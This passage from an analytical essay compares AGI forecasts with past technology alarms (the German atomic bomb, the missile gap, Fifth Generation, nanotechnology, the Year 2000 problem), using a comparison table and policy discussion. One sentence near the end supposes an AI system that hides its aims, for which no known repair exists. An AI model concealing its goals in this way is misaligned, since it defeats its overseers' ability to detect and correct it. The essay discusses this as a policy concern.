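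Most of the evidence for the sociology of expectations comes from detailed case studies, which researchers usually chose because expectations had obviously mattered in them. They rarely study promises that attracted no money, so their work shows how expectations can change what people do but not how often or by how much. Nor can it be used to judge whether a forecast is right, since promises attracted money to both the atomic bomb, which worked, and Strategic Computing's thinking machines, which didn't.

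### How AGI compares

The five cases differ most in whether the threat came from a rival or a fault, whether anyone could check the predicted date, and whether anyone knew the remedy.

| Case | Rival or fault? | Could anyone check the forecast? | Was there a known remedy? | Safety or restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Rival | Not until Allied troops reached the laboratories | Only deterrence, by a bomb nobody had yet built | The scientists' petition failed; civilian control came in 1946 |
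| Missile gap | Rival | Yes, by satellite from 1960–61 | Yes, better-protected forces | Safer basing, but a much larger arsenal |
| Fifth Generation | Rival | Yes, both projects had schedules | No | No separate money for safety |
| Nanotechnology | A promise, with a feared fault | Hardly, because it had few firm dates | No | At most 6% of the first budget, and about 1% in 2006 by an outside count |
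| Year 2000 problem | Fault | Yes, to the second | Yes, slow but routine repair | Nearly all the money went on prevention |
| AGI | Both | Partly | Not yet | Mostly voluntary measures |

In the three cases about a rival, Washington's main response was to build more of the technology. It kept building after learning that Germany had no bomb and that the Soviet Union had only a few missiles. The Year 2000 problem was purely a fault, and nearly all the money went on prevention. This small sample suggests that the response to a forecast of AGI depends heavily on whether officials take it as news about China or as news about a machine that may not do what its makers intend. The US-China commission that proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024 took it as news about China.

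AGI forecasts share several weaknesses with the earlier alarms. People who warn of a Chinese race to AGI often infer China's plans from what they expect China to want, as happened with Soviet plans in the missile gap. Their warnings can also go beyond the evidence, as Sam Altman's reported claim in 2017 about a Chinese AGI project did. AI forecasters sometimes work for companies that gain from their forecasts, as the Air Force gained from forecasts of a missile gap, and much of the best evidence is secret, as the U-2 photographs were. Cooper's insistence on dates shows that planners may include a schedule because it helps sell the plan.

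The comparison with AI is flawed in several ways. The earlier forecasts were wrong largely because the rival was doing less than people feared, and in 1958 the sign of this was a lack of Soviet tests. By contrast, AI tests are public, and forecasters have mostly underestimated the results. Sceptics who cite Strategic Computing also have to explain why today's models can do many of the things that DARPA promised but could not deliver, such as understanding ordinary speech.

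Private companies are also paying for most of the AI race. Roosevelt and Kennedy could have slowed their programmes by spending less, but cutting every federal AI budget would hardly slow companies that pay for their own data centres.

Programmers could make the Year 2000 repairs because they fully understood the fault. Nobody has an equivalent repair for an AI system that hides its aims, so a government could accept the warning, spend the money and still not fix the problem. Work on this problem is more like atomic research before 1941, when scientists were still finding out whether a bomb would work.

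The last difference is that no satellite can settle the argument over when AGI will arrive. Still, the satellite photographs of 1960 and 1961 showed only how many missiles the Soviet Union had at the time, and this alone brought most agencies' forecasts for 1963 down from between 200 and 700 to 75–125, which turned out to be about right. Evaluators who work inside AI companies could do something similar by measuring how much of the research AI already does. METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic was a first attempt, though outsiders can't check it well.
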